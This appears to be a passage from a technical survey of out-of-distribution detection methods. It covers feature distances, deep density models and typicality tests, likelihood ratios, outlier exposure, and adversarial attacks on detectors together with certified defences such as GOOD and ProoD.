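The original rule can also cause many false alarms, because a single unit outside its range triggers one. If a box covers 1,000 training images, a new image from the same source has a 2 in 1,001 chance of setting a new minimum or maximum for any given unit, assuming continuous activations. With 512 units, an image will have about one unit out of range on average. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts the units outside their range for each box and uses the smallest count as the score. The user can then raise an alarm only when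 the score exceeds a threshold. The method also monitors convolutional layers, recording the minimum, the maximum and the share of positive values in each grid of activations.

### Memory and time

The memory requirements differ by a factor of several hundred. The figures below assume 2,048 features, 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, and four bytes per number.

| Method | What it stores | Memory | Work for each input |
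|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Class means, one matrix | 25 MB | One matrix product, 1,000 distances |
| Relative Mahalanobis | The same, plus one mean and matrix | 42 MB | Two matrix products, 1,001 distances |
| Nearest neighbours | All training features | 10.5 GB | Search through the stored vectors |
| ViM | One projection matrix | Up to 17 MB | One matrix product |
| One-class SVM, ν = 0.05 | Support vectors | At least 0.5 GB | One comparison per support vector |
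| Deep SVDD | One centre and a second network | Mostly the network | A pass through the second network |
| Bounding boxes, one per class | Two numbers per unit and class | 16 MB | Two comparisons per unit |

Normalising the features adds almost nothing to these requirements. Nearest neighbours can need much less memory and time than the table shows. In an ImageNet test by Sun and colleagues, keeping a random 1% of the training features (about 0.1 GB) instead of all of them raised the FPR95 only from 38.5% to 39.2%. A softmax score took 7.0 milliseconds per image, nearly all of it spent running the network. Searching all the stored features brought the total to about 10 milliseconds, and searching 1% of them added no measurable delay.

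The Mahalanobis score took 36 milliseconds in the same test, but it can be computed faster. Repeating the matrix product for each of the 1,000 classes takes about as much arithmetic as running ResNet-50. Transforming the feature vector once and comparing it with transformed class means gives the same result with roughly a thousandth of the arithmetic.

### Why the features can matter more than the distance

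A distance can only use differences that the features preserve. If a network gives a foreign sign and a familiar one the same feature vector, no distance formula can separate them. Training a classifier on a short list of signs does little to make it preserve details that don't help tell those signs apart. A network pretrained on varied images is more likely to preserve them.

Changing how a network is trained can reverse the ranking of the distances. Müller and Hein tested two versions of ResNet-50. With conventional training, the Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 49.5%, and nearest neighbours had 67.8%. The other version used contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space and pushes other images away. On that version, the Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 95.5%, and nearest neighbours had 47.0%.

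Better features can also improve a detector without changing its formula. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, applied nearest neighbours to DINOv2, a foundation model trained on unlabelled images. The average FPR95 on the same four OOD image collections was 29.3%, compared with 54.7% for the standard ResNet-50. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet made detection worse on three of the four, although fine-tuning often helps smaller networks.

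*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 detectors on eight networks. Against NINCO, a near-OOD collection that people had checked for stray ImageNet objects, the lowest FPR95 was 59.4% on ResNet-50 and 16.9% on EVA02-L, a larger network with much more pretraining.

The strongest argument for concentrating on features comes from Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*. They kept pretrained networks frozen, meaning that they left the weights unchanged, and fitted detectors to the features of ID data without using class labels. One detector was a Mahalanobis score with a single mean and covariance:

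s(x) = (h − μ)ᵀ (V + λI)⁻¹ (h − μ).

Here V is the covariance of all the training features, and λI, with λ = 0.0001, keeps the matrix invertible. Without λI, this is the background distance that the relative Mahalanobis score subtracts. The other detector, ReSCOPED, trains a diffusion model with about 8 million parameters on the features and uses it to measure the slope and curvature of the data's density near the input.

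The main image tests used three sizes of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. The table gives AUROCs for two near-OOD tasks, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and 200 ImageNet classes against two sets of similar images:

| Network | CIFAR, Mahalanobis | CIFAR, ReSCOPED | ImageNet, Mahalanobis | ImageNet, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.707 | 0.614 |
| Base | 0.923 | 0.919 | 0.797 | 0.834 |
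| Large | 0.970 | 0.969 | 0.887 | 0.882 |

On ImageNet, replacing the small network with the large one raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by 0.18, while the choice of detector changed the AUROC by only 0.005 on the large network. The simpler detector also took less computation because it needs no second network.

Results for language models were less uniform. When the task was to recognise requests to a digital assistant that matched none of its known purposes, the Mahalanobis AUROC was 0.791 with features from BERT, an older language model, and rose from 0.856 to 0.903 as the newer Qwen3 model grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. But when the task was to separate film reviews from other text, BERT features gave a higher AUROC (0.965) than those of the largest Qwen3 model (0.951). ReSCOPED improved from 0.764 to 0.949 on this second task as Qwen3 grew, so the two detectors again converged.

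Barkley and colleagues compared only two detectors, and their finding doesn't extend to every distance or every large network. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested the much larger DINOv3-7B (6.7 billion parameters) on 655 images that ImageNet's creators had mistakenly assigned to one of its classes. The original Mahalanobis score, which uses class means, had an FPR95 of 93.0%. Normalising the features reduced it to 74.8%, and subtracting the background distance as well reduced it to 64.4%.

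## Density models and reconstruction error

A classifier's features preserve mainly what helps to tell the training classes apart. A density model learns from the inputs alone, without labels. An engineer fits a function p(x) that is high where training data are common, then gives each new input the score

s(x) = −log p(x),

so that inputs in low-density regions raise an alarm. Apart from constants, the squared Mahalanobis distance to a single mean is already such a score, for a Gaussian fitted to feature vectors. Most deep density models work on pixels instead.

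A density is a probability per unit of volume, so it can exceed one. Researchers call p(x) the likelihood of x. They often report it in bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x)/d, where d is the number of values in the input. Fewer bits per dimension mean a higher likelihood.

### How the models supply a likelihood

An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN assigns a probability to each colour value given the values before it. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities gives log p(x) exactly.

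A normalizing flow is an invertible network f that turns an image into a vector z of the same size, which training pushes towards a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. Its likelihood is

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The last term, the volume term, corrects for stretching. If f doubles distances in one dimension, points that filled one unit of x spread over two units of z, so the density at x is twice the density at z.

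A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which maps an image to a distribution q(z|x) over short codes, and a decoder, which maps a code back to an image. The exact likelihood would require an integral over all possible codes, so the VAE supplies a lower bound:

log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The expectation measures how well the decoder rebuilds the image. The other term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the distribution of the image's codes differs from the prior p(z).

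Diffusion models add noise to an image in many small steps and train a network to remove it. A weighted sum of the network's errors over all noise levels gives a similar bound on the likelihood.

### House numbers with a higher likelihood than the training data

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow called Glow on several image collections and measured its likelihoods on others. The table gives average bits per dimension:

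| Glow trained on | Training images | Test images from the same source | OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | House numbers: 2.389 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.902 | 2.958 | Handwritten digits: 1.833 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the house-number images needed about 3,300 fewer bits each than the CIFAR-10 test images. PixelCNN and a VAE showed the same pattern. Averaging five Glow models left the gap almost unchanged, and stopping training early would not have removed it. The effect is not symmetric, since a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers.

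In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) measured an AUROC of 0.16 for an autoregressive model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on images of house numbers, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the gap by the lower contrast of the house numbers. For two datasets with the same mean, they approximate the difference in average log-likelihood between OOD data q and training data p* as

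½ Tr[H(Σ_q − Σ_p*)],

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at the mean and the Σ are the covariances of the data. If log p curves downwards in every direction, data with less variance get a higher average likelihood. House numbers have less variance than CIFAR-10 in all three colour channels. The team confirmed the prediction by shrinking the contrast of both datasets, which raised both likelihoods. The formula is only a local approximation, however, and the derivation covers a version of Glow with a constant volume term. In the ordinary version, that term varied between images and accounted for the house numbers' advantage.

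Another explanation, from *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, is that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels and general-purpose transformations that are not specific to the training images. The pixels of a smooth surface are easy to predict from their neighbours, whatever the surface depicts. In Nalisnick and colleagues' tests, images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model.

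The failure also occurs without deep networks. Wang and colleagues fitted a multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10 pixels, and its AUROC for detecting images of house numbers was 0.02.

### The typical set

The Gaussian case shows how an input can have a high density and still be very unusual. Let x have d = 3,072 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

log p(x) = −(d/2) log 2π − ‖x‖²/2.

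Each squared coordinate has mean 1 and variance 2, so the squared length ‖x‖² has mean 3,072 and standard deviation √6,144, or about 78. Almost every sample therefore lies between 53 and 58 units from the origin. The squared length is zero at the origin, so the log density there is 3,072/2 = 1,536 nats (natural-log units) higher than at a typical point. The density is therefore about 10⁶⁶⁷ times as high.

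Samples still never fall near the origin, because there is almost no volume there. Doubling the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions multiplies its volume by 2³⁰⁷², and this growth outweighs the fall in density until a radius of about 55. If the Gaussian described images, the origin would be the average image, perhaps a uniform grey, and the model would in practice never generate it even though it would have the highest density of any image.

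The typical set collects the inputs whose log density is close to the average. With entropy H, the average of −log p(x), it contains every x for which

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε.

For the Gaussian, this condition becomes ½|‖x‖² − d| ≤ ε. Setting ε = 78 gives a thin shell of points with squared lengths from 2,916 to 3,228, which holds about 95% of the samples. At the origin, the left-hand side is 1,536, far above the limit.

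### Testing for typicality

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this definition into a test. For a batch of M inputs, the statistic is

ε̂ = |(1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − Ĥ|,

where Ĥ is the average of −log p over the training set. To set the threshold, the user draws many batches of M images from held-out ID data, computes ε̂ for each and takes the 99th percentile. An alarm can then mean that the likelihoods are too low or too high. The test needs only the likelihoods, whereas many general two-sample tests also need training data at run time.

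The table shows the share of OOD batches that the test rejected when the model was Glow. The test wrongly rejected 1% to 2% of ID batches.

| Trained on | Tested on | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Handwritten digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Printed letters | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

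For a single input, M = 1 and the statistic is |−log p(x) − Ĥ|. The test has little power when ID likelihoods vary widely. Suppose the log-likelihoods of ID images have standard deviation σ, and those of OOD images have the same spread but a mean 1.5σ higher. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the test detects about 14% of single OOD images. In a batch of ten, the standard deviation of the average log-likelihood falls to σ/√10 while the gap remains 1.5σ, so the test detects about 98% of OOD batches.

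The Gaussian example is consistent with this, even though the origin can be rejected as a single input, because one Gaussian sample consists of 3,072 independent coordinates and its log density is therefore itself a sum over a large batch. Pixels depend heavily on one another, so the log-likelihoods of natural images may not cluster as tightly. In Wang and colleagues' single-input tests with autoregressive models, flagging both high and low likelihoods raised the AUROC for house numbers against CIFAR-10 from 0.16 to 0.69, but lowered it for celebrity faces against CIFAR-10 from 0.88 to 0.77.

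A larger batch doesn't help if the OOD data have the same average likelihood as the training data. With PixelCNN trained on clothing, the test rejected only 1% of batches of printed letters at all three batch sizes. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it rejected about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches even with 150 images per batch.

Wang and colleagues proposed a different single-input test, which checks the order of a model's prediction errors as well as their size. If an autoregressive model predicts a familiar image well, its errors should be uncorrelated from pixel to pixel, like white noise. Its errors on an unfamiliar image may be correlated. The test sums the squared correlations between errors at chosen distances in the image. Its AUROC was 0.83 for distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 images and 0.97 for distinguishing faces from them. A linear version with no deep network reached 0.95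 for house numbers, which suggests that separating these datasets requires little information about what the images show.

### Likelihood ratios and complexity corrections

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) found the same problem with bacterial DNA. They trained an autoregressive model on sequences from known bacteria, and its likelihood separated these from sequences of unknown bacteria with an AUROC of only 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on the percentage of G and C bases in a sequence, which can be similar in unrelated bacteria.

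Their remedy treats an input as a background part x_B and a meaningful part x_S, with p(x) = p(x_B)p(x_S). They train another model, p₀, on copies of the training data in which they have replaced randomly chosen values, typically 10% to 20% of them. The replacements destroy meaningful patterns but leave the general statistics roughly intact. The ratio

log p(x) − log p₀(x)

then cancels the background, provided that both models capture it equally well. A low ratio suggests an OOD input. For clothing against handwritten digits, the AUROC rose from about 0.09 to above 0.99. Ren and colleagues chose the settings for this experiment with a third dataset, printed letters, as example outliers.

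The correction doesn't always help. *Resultant* (2024) calculates how much it widens the gap between the average ID and OOD scores:

E_OOD[log p₀(x)] − E_ID[log p₀(x)].

The gap grows only if the background model gives OOD data a higher average likelihood than in-distribution data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) adds the practical objection that a user must first identify the background statistics and then train a model of them, and random replacement is a guess at those statistics. Choi, Yoon and colleagues found in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) that detectors trained with perturbed inputs as substitute outliers fail on some OOD datasets.

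*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) avoids training a background model by using an ordinary image compressor, such as PNG. If L(x) is the length of the compressed file in bits, the score is

s(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x).

A simple image has a high likelihood but also a small compressed file, so the subtraction removes much of its advantage. Suppose the compressor uses 3.5 bits per dimension for a house number and 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. With the Glow likelihoods above, the scores per dimension are 2.4 − 3.5 = −1.1 and 3.5 − 5.5 = −2.0, so the house number now scores as more abnormal. The score is also a likelihood ratio, with the compressor in place of p₀.

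In Wang and colleagues' comparison, a compressor ratio with an autoregressive model reached an AUROC of 0.86 for house numbers against CIFAR-10 and 0.99 for CIFAR-10 against faces. Its AUROC was 0.39, worse than chance, for CIFAR-10 against a small version of ImageNet.

*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) extends the correction to diffusion models, where an image's complexity strongly affects the errors at low noise levels. Earlier diffusion detectors all relied on reconstruction.

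### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder compresses an input into a short code and rebuilds it. Engineers train it on normal data only and use the reconstruction error as the score:

s(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖²,

where E is the encoder and D the decoder. The code is too short to describe every possible input, so the network should learn to describe the normal ones and rebuild others badly. The residual in ViM is the same idea in linear form, applied to feature vectors.

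Training does not force an autoencoder to reconstruct outliers badly. Suppose the training points lie along the line x₂ = x₁, and a linear autoencoder with a one-dimensional code learns to project onto that line. It reconstructs (1, −1) as (0, 0), a squared error of 2, but it reconstructs (100, 100) perfectly, however far that point is from the training data. The Kullback–Leibler term of a VAE can detect this outlier because its code is extreme. A longer code makes the problem worse, since an autoencoder that can copy any input may also reconstruct outliers well. A very short code produces large errors on normal inputs too.

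Low-contrast images can also get lower reconstruction error. If the datasets have equal means, a poor decoder that always outputs the average training image has an expected squared error equal to the total pixel variance of the dataset being tested. Using the variances reported by Nalisnick and colleagues (2018), this error is about 189 for CIFAR-10 and 156 for house numbers, so the house numbers would get the lower error despite being OOD.

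Diffusion detectors add noise to an input, use the network to remove it and compare the result with the original. The amount of noise plays the same role as the length of the code in an autoencoder. A little noise leaves most of the image visible, so the network can restore almost any input. If the noise is heavy, the network cannot recover the lost details even when the image is similar to its training data.

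In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet, on photographs of textures. They added noise up to steps 49, 98 and 147 of a 249-step scale, and the model often accurately reconstructed textures it had never trained on. Detection using the diffusion loss as the score failed badly on textures but worked reasonably well on photographs of plants and animals. A network that learns to repair edges and repeated patterns in ImageNet can evidently do the same in unfamiliar images.

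### What a density cannot guarantee

Even with a perfect model of p(x), no single-input score can beat chance against every possible OOD distribution, as Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. Their proof assumes that different inputs can share a score. It groups inputs by score, then constructs an OOD distribution that produces each score as often as the ID distribution does but favours different inputs within each group. Because the scores have the same distribution in both cases, the detector flags OOD inputs exactly as often as ID inputs.

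In the Gaussian example, rotating every sample onto a single line through the origin would leave its length unchanged. The new data would look nothing like the old, but their log densities would have the same distribution, so neither a likelihood threshold nor a typicality test could detect the change from single inputs. The theorem also applies to softmax scores and feature distances. A useful guarantee must therefore restrict the OOD distributions it covers.

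Density is sufficient for detection if all OOD inputs lie outside the support of p, the region where training data can occur. Their true density is then zero, so a perfect model detects all of them. Zhang and colleagues consider this plausible for photographs of objects and house numbers, and conclude that the observed failures are estimation errors. Very small errors can cause such failures. Suppose there are a million equally likely normal images and 10,000 house numbers that should have probability zero. If a model moves 1% of its total probability to the house numbers, spread evenly, each becomes slightly more likely than each normal image. The average loss on normal images rises by only about 0.01 nats, from 13.82 to 13.83, and 99% of the images that the model generates still look normal.

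When the supports of the ID and OOD distributions overlap, a better density model can be a worse detector. For example, suppose ID data come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The exact ID density gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model whose mean is wrongly placed far to the left reaches 0.921, because it ranks larger values as more abnormal. Li and colleagues use this example to show that the relevant quantity is p(x|OOD)/p(x), which depends on what the OOD data look like, rather than p(x). Similarly, they found that detection of near-OOD images from ResNet-50 features steadily improved as they made the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis score fit ImageNet worse.

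Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, object that a density depends on the encoding of the data. If pixel brightness x ranges from 0 to 1 with density 2x, a bright pixel at 0.9 has density 1.8 and a dark one at 0.1 has density 0.2. Storing x⁴ instead of x loses no information, but the densities become 0.62 and 50, so the dark pixel looks more normal. Le Lan and Dinh proved that, for any strictly positive density on a convex space, an invertible re-encoding can give the points almost any chosen set of positive densities. In two or more dimensions, a re-encoding can even swap the densities of two chosen points without changing the overall distribution. Typicality tests have the same weakness because they use the same densities.

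The re-encoding needn't be extreme to matter in practice. Glow's likelihood gap between house numbers and CIFAR-10 test images is 1.075 bits per dimension. Stretching the space around the house numbers by an average factor of 2.1 per colour value, relative to the space around the CIFAR-10 images, would cancel it.

A point with zero density still has zero density after any such re-encoding, so this result also doesn't apply when the supports are disjoint. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that they are disjoint, because even slight Gaussian noise in the images makes the density positive everywhere. Such noise rules out exact separation, but a density that is positive only because of it could still be far too small to cause many errors. Nobody can directly test whether the supports of two real image sources overlap.

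A density ratio avoids the encoding problem without assuming disjoint supports, because re-encoding multiplies both densities by the same factor. If the denominator is the true OOD density, thresholding the ratio also gives the highest power attainable at every false-alarm rate. But choosing the denominator requires an explicit guess about what the OOD inputs will be.

Another way to build in such knowledge is to choose which differences the density describes, for instance by fitting it to a foundation model's features instead of pixels. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds, in which dogs and cats are equally common. A density over breeds makes every dog look 100 times more unusual than every cat, while a density over the two species treats them alike, which is better for a user who wants to detect other animals.

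## Training on known outliers and naming unknown classes in text

A density ratio requires a guess about what OOD inputs will look like. Outlier exposure uses examples as that guess, training the classifier on data from outside its classes. With an image-text model, a user can instead name things outside the known classes, and the model compares the image with those names.

### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add a large collection of outliers to a classifier's usual training data. The classifier must still name the class of each ID image, but on an outlier it should spread its probability evenly over the K classes. The training loss is

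E_ID[−log p_y(x)] + λ E_out[−(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x′)],

where p_y is the probability of the correct class and x′ is an outlier. The second term is smallest when every class has probability 1/K. With ten classes, an even prediction has a loss of 2.30, while a prediction of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others has a loss of 4.15. In operation, the detector is simply the softmax baseline.

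A short calculation shows what the loss teaches. Let p(x) be the density of ID images and q(x) the density of the outliers. A network flexible enough to minimise the loss at every x would predict

pₖ(x) = w P(k|x) + (1 − w)/K, with w = p(x) / (p(x) + λq(x)),

where P(k|x) is the true probability of class k for an ID image. The classifier therefore learns a density ratio without modelling either density. Take ten classes, λ = 0.5 (the value used for images) and an image whose class would be certain if it were ID. Its top probability is 0.70 if it is equally common in both sources, and 0.12 if it is 100 times as common among the outliers. Where neither source has any images, the loss sets no target, and the prediction depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

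The gains were large, even though the outliers in training came from different datasets than those in the tests:

| Classifier trained on | AUROC before | AUROC after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Places365 | 0.665 | 0.906 | 63.5% | 28.2% |

The false-alarm columns give the share of ID images flagged as OOD at the threshold that detects 95% of OOD images. Hendrycks and colleagues call this figure FPR95, but they treat OOD inputs as the positive class, so it isn't comparable with the FPR95 of most other papers.

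A similar method also helps density models. An autoregressive model of CIFAR-10 was fine-tuned with a loss that penalised it unless it gave outliers a clearly lower likelihood than in-distribution images. This raised its AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.158 to 0.758.

### Which outliers to use

The outliers used in training needn't resemble the ones that appear later. A house-number classifier trained with ordinary photographs as outliers became better at detecting emojis and printed letters. But the training outliers must be varied. When Hendrycks and colleagues took them from ten classes of CIFAR-100, a CIFAR-10 classifier had an average area under the precision-recall curve of 0.785, where chance was about 0.17. With 30 classes it reached 0.851, and adding more classes barely helped. The number of images mattered less, and 50,000 outliers worked almost as well as the full collection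 of 80 million.

The network learns little from outliers that are too easy to recognise. When noisy copies of the training images served as outliers, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and detected new kinds of outlier no better than before. In the text experiments, editing the outliers to look more like the ID text removed superficial clues and improved detection. However, concentrating on the hardest outliers made the detector slightly worse at recognising noise.

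The benefit for near-OOD inputs depends heavily on the collection of outliers. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) used outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, and the AUROC of a CIFAR-10 classifier against CIFAR-100 rose from 0.843 to 0.924. Both CIFAR datasets are subsets of that collection, so although they removed the CIFAR images from the outliers, the remaining ones came from the same source as the test images.

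*Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) used outliers from another collection, OpenImages. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, outlier exposure raised the AUROC against photographs of classrooms from 0.764 to 1.000, but the AUROC against CIFAR-10 was almost unchanged, going from 0.777 to 0.774. The two studies used different networks and different known classes, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the collection. They do show that outlier exposure can greatly improve detection of one kind of outlier without improving detection of another.

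### Synthetic outliers

Generating outliers avoids the need to collect them. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a network that generates images near the boundary of the known classes. Its images raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC from 0.881 to 0.896, and adding real outliers then raised it to 0.972.

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, generate feature vectors instead of images. They fit a Gaussian to the features of each class, with a shared covariance matrix, as the Mahalanobis score does. They then draw points from each Gaussian and keep only those with very low density, which they call virtual outliers. The final layer of the network converts each one directly into logits, from which they compute the energy E. A small extra network φ turns the energy into an estimated probability of being in-distribution:

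1 / (1 + exp(φ(E))).

Training raises this probability for real examples and lowers it for virtual outliers.

The virtual outliers lie close to the real data. With 1,024 features, the least likely of 10,000 draws is only about 8% farther from the class mean, in Mahalanobis distance, than a typical draw. Training on these points can tighten the boundary around the known classes, but it gives the network no examples from farther away.

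The main tests used object detectors, networks that locate and classify the objects in a picture. For a detector trained on driving scenes and tested on OOD objects from everyday photographs, VOS had an FPR95 of 44.3%, compared with 60.1% for the energy score and 47.1% for the best earlier method. The detector's accuracy on known objects hardly changed. But VOS did slightly worse than the energy score on an ImageNet test with CLIP features, for which *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lists an average FPR95 of 41.3% for VOS and 39.9% for the energy score.

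### Small changes that defeat a detector

Training on outliers does not protect a detector from an attacker who alters an OOD image to make it pass as normal. The attacker computes how the classifier's confidence depends on each pixel and changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises that confidence. ODIN takes the same kind of step to improve detection.

Many tiny changes can add up to a large effect. Suppose the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image range from 0 to 1 and the attacker may change each by ε = 0.01, which is hardly visible. If a logit changes on average by 0.3 per unit of change in each value, the combined effect is 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 9.2. If ten logits start equal, raising one by 9.2 raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.999. Real networks aren't linear, so attackers usually use projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient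 after each one and keeps every value within ε of the original.

In an example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outlier exposure correctly had low confidence on a photograph of a chimpanzee, but became overconfident after an attack on the image with ε = 0.01.

Testing a detector against attacks can overestimate its robustness, because a stronger attack may exist. The risk is greater for OOD images, since training a network to spread its predictions evenly across classes can make its output completely flat around them. Gradient-based attacks then fail because the gradient is zero, even if a vulnerable point lies nearby. Meinke and colleagues used several attacks and starting points, and found two published defences much less robust than their developers had reported.

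### A provable ceiling on confidence

A certificate replaces the search for attacks with a proof that covers every image within the permitted distance. Bitterwolf and colleagues use interval bound propagation, which calculates a lower and an upper limit for each unit in the network, one layer at a time. The input limits are x − ε and x + ε. For a layer with weights W and constants b, the next limits are

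upper = σ(W₊ · upper + W₋ · lower + b),
lower = σ(W₊ · lower + W₋ · upper + b),

where W₊ contains the positive weights, W₋ contains the negative ones, and σ is the activation function, which must never decrease. Suppose a unit computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 from x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, with ε = 0.01. Its largest possible value is 2(0.51) − 3(0.39) + 1 = 0.85, and its smallest is 2(0.49) − 3(0.41) + 1 = 0.75.

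At the last layer, the same arithmetic gives an upper limit uₖₗ on the difference between any two logits, zₖ − zₗ. The confidence then satisfies

max pₖ ≤ maxₖ 1 / Σₗ exp(−uₖₗ), with uₖₖ = 0.

For example, if no logit can exceed another by more than 1, a ten-class network's confidence is at most 1/(1 + 9e⁻¹), or about 23%. For the chimpanzee, the team's own classifier had a proven upper bound of 22.7% on its confidence over all changes up to 0.01.

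Interval bounds can be much wider than the true range because they ignore dependence between units. If two units both copy an input between 0.49 and 0.51, their difference is always zero, but the interval calculation gives −0.02 to 0.02. This excess grows from layer to layer. The team's method, GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection), therefore trains the network to have a low ceiling on its training outliers and uses fairly shallow networks.

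How well this works depends on the task. When GOOD classified house numbers and the OOD images came from CIFAR-10, its guaranteed AUROC was 0.981 for changes up to 0.03. The guaranteed AUROC is calculated by setting each OOD image's confidence to its proven upper bound and leaving the ID images unaltered. When GOOD classified handwritten digits and the OOD images were letters, its ordinary AUROC was 0.990, but its guaranteed AUROC for much larger changes, up to 0.3, was only 0.033.

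Some of the training outliers for CIFAR-10 showed CIFAR-10 classes, so lowering the confidence ceiling for all outliers also lowered confidence on ID images. Lowering it only for the easiest 80% of outliers raised the ordinary AUROC against CIFAR-100 from 0.700 to 0.856 but reduced the guaranteed AUROC from 0.542 to 0.423.

ProoD, the method of Meinke and colleagues, avoids most of the loss in accuracy by using two networks. A small one, the discriminator, estimates the probability p_in(x) that an image is in-distribution. A full-sized classifier supplies the class probabilities cₖ(x), and the combined prediction is

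pₖ(x) = p_in(x) cₖ(x) + (1 − p_in(x))/K.

Since cₖ cannot exceed 1, an upper bound on p_in is enough to limit the confidence. With ten classes and a proven upper bound of 0.1 on p_in, no class can have a probability above 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The classifier needs no certificate and can have any design.

The table compares methods on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the OOD images and changes of up to 0.01. GOOD applies its ceiling to 80% of the outliers here.

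| Method | Classification accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, strongest attack found | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 0.973 | 0.000 | None |
| GOOD | 87.4% | 0.908 | 0.768 | 0.434 |
| ProoD's discriminator alone | Not a classifier | 0.726 | 0.664 | 0.656 |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |

ProoD keeps the accuracy of an ordinary network and matches the ordinary detection performance of outlier exposure, but gives up part of the discriminator's guarantee to do so. On larger photographs of nine kinds of animal, its guaranteed AUROC was 0.674 against aircraft and 0.575 against flowers. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, its guaranteed AUROC against photographs was only 0.17 to 0.23.

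These guarantees are much better than nothing, since an attack can reduce an ordinary detector's AUROC almost to zero. They're still too weak for a system that must withstand attacks at a fixed threshold. Meinke and colleagues found that no method they tested, including their own, could guarantee a useful false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. The guarantees also cover only altered OOD images, so an attacker could still alter normal images to cause false alarms.

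ProoD provides another guarantee, for inputs very far from the training data. Many networks are piecewise linear, so as an input moves far enough away in almost any direction, the gaps between the logits keep growing and the confidence approaches 1. To prevent this, ProoD makes the weights in the discriminator's last layer negative. The activations feeding that layer cannot be negative, so if they grow with distance, they drive p_in towards zero and every class probability towards 1/K.

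### Certificates from random noise, and recent defences

Interval bounds become useless on large networks. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, instead certify the average prediction of a network over many noisy copies of an image. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, this average changes gradually, whatever the network's design. Moving the image by a Euclidean distance r can raise the confidence from p to at most

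p + √(2/π) · r/σ.

With p = 0.2, σ = 0.25 and r = 0.1, the ceiling is 0.52. But changing all 3,072 colour values by 0.01 moves the image by 0.55, and the formula then gives a ceiling above 1, which guarantees nothing. The certificate also applies only to the averaged classifier, and it holds only with high probability because a computer estimates the average from random samples. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) applies randomised smoothing to anomaly detection in time series and measures changes by dynamic time warping, a distance that allows for stretching in time.

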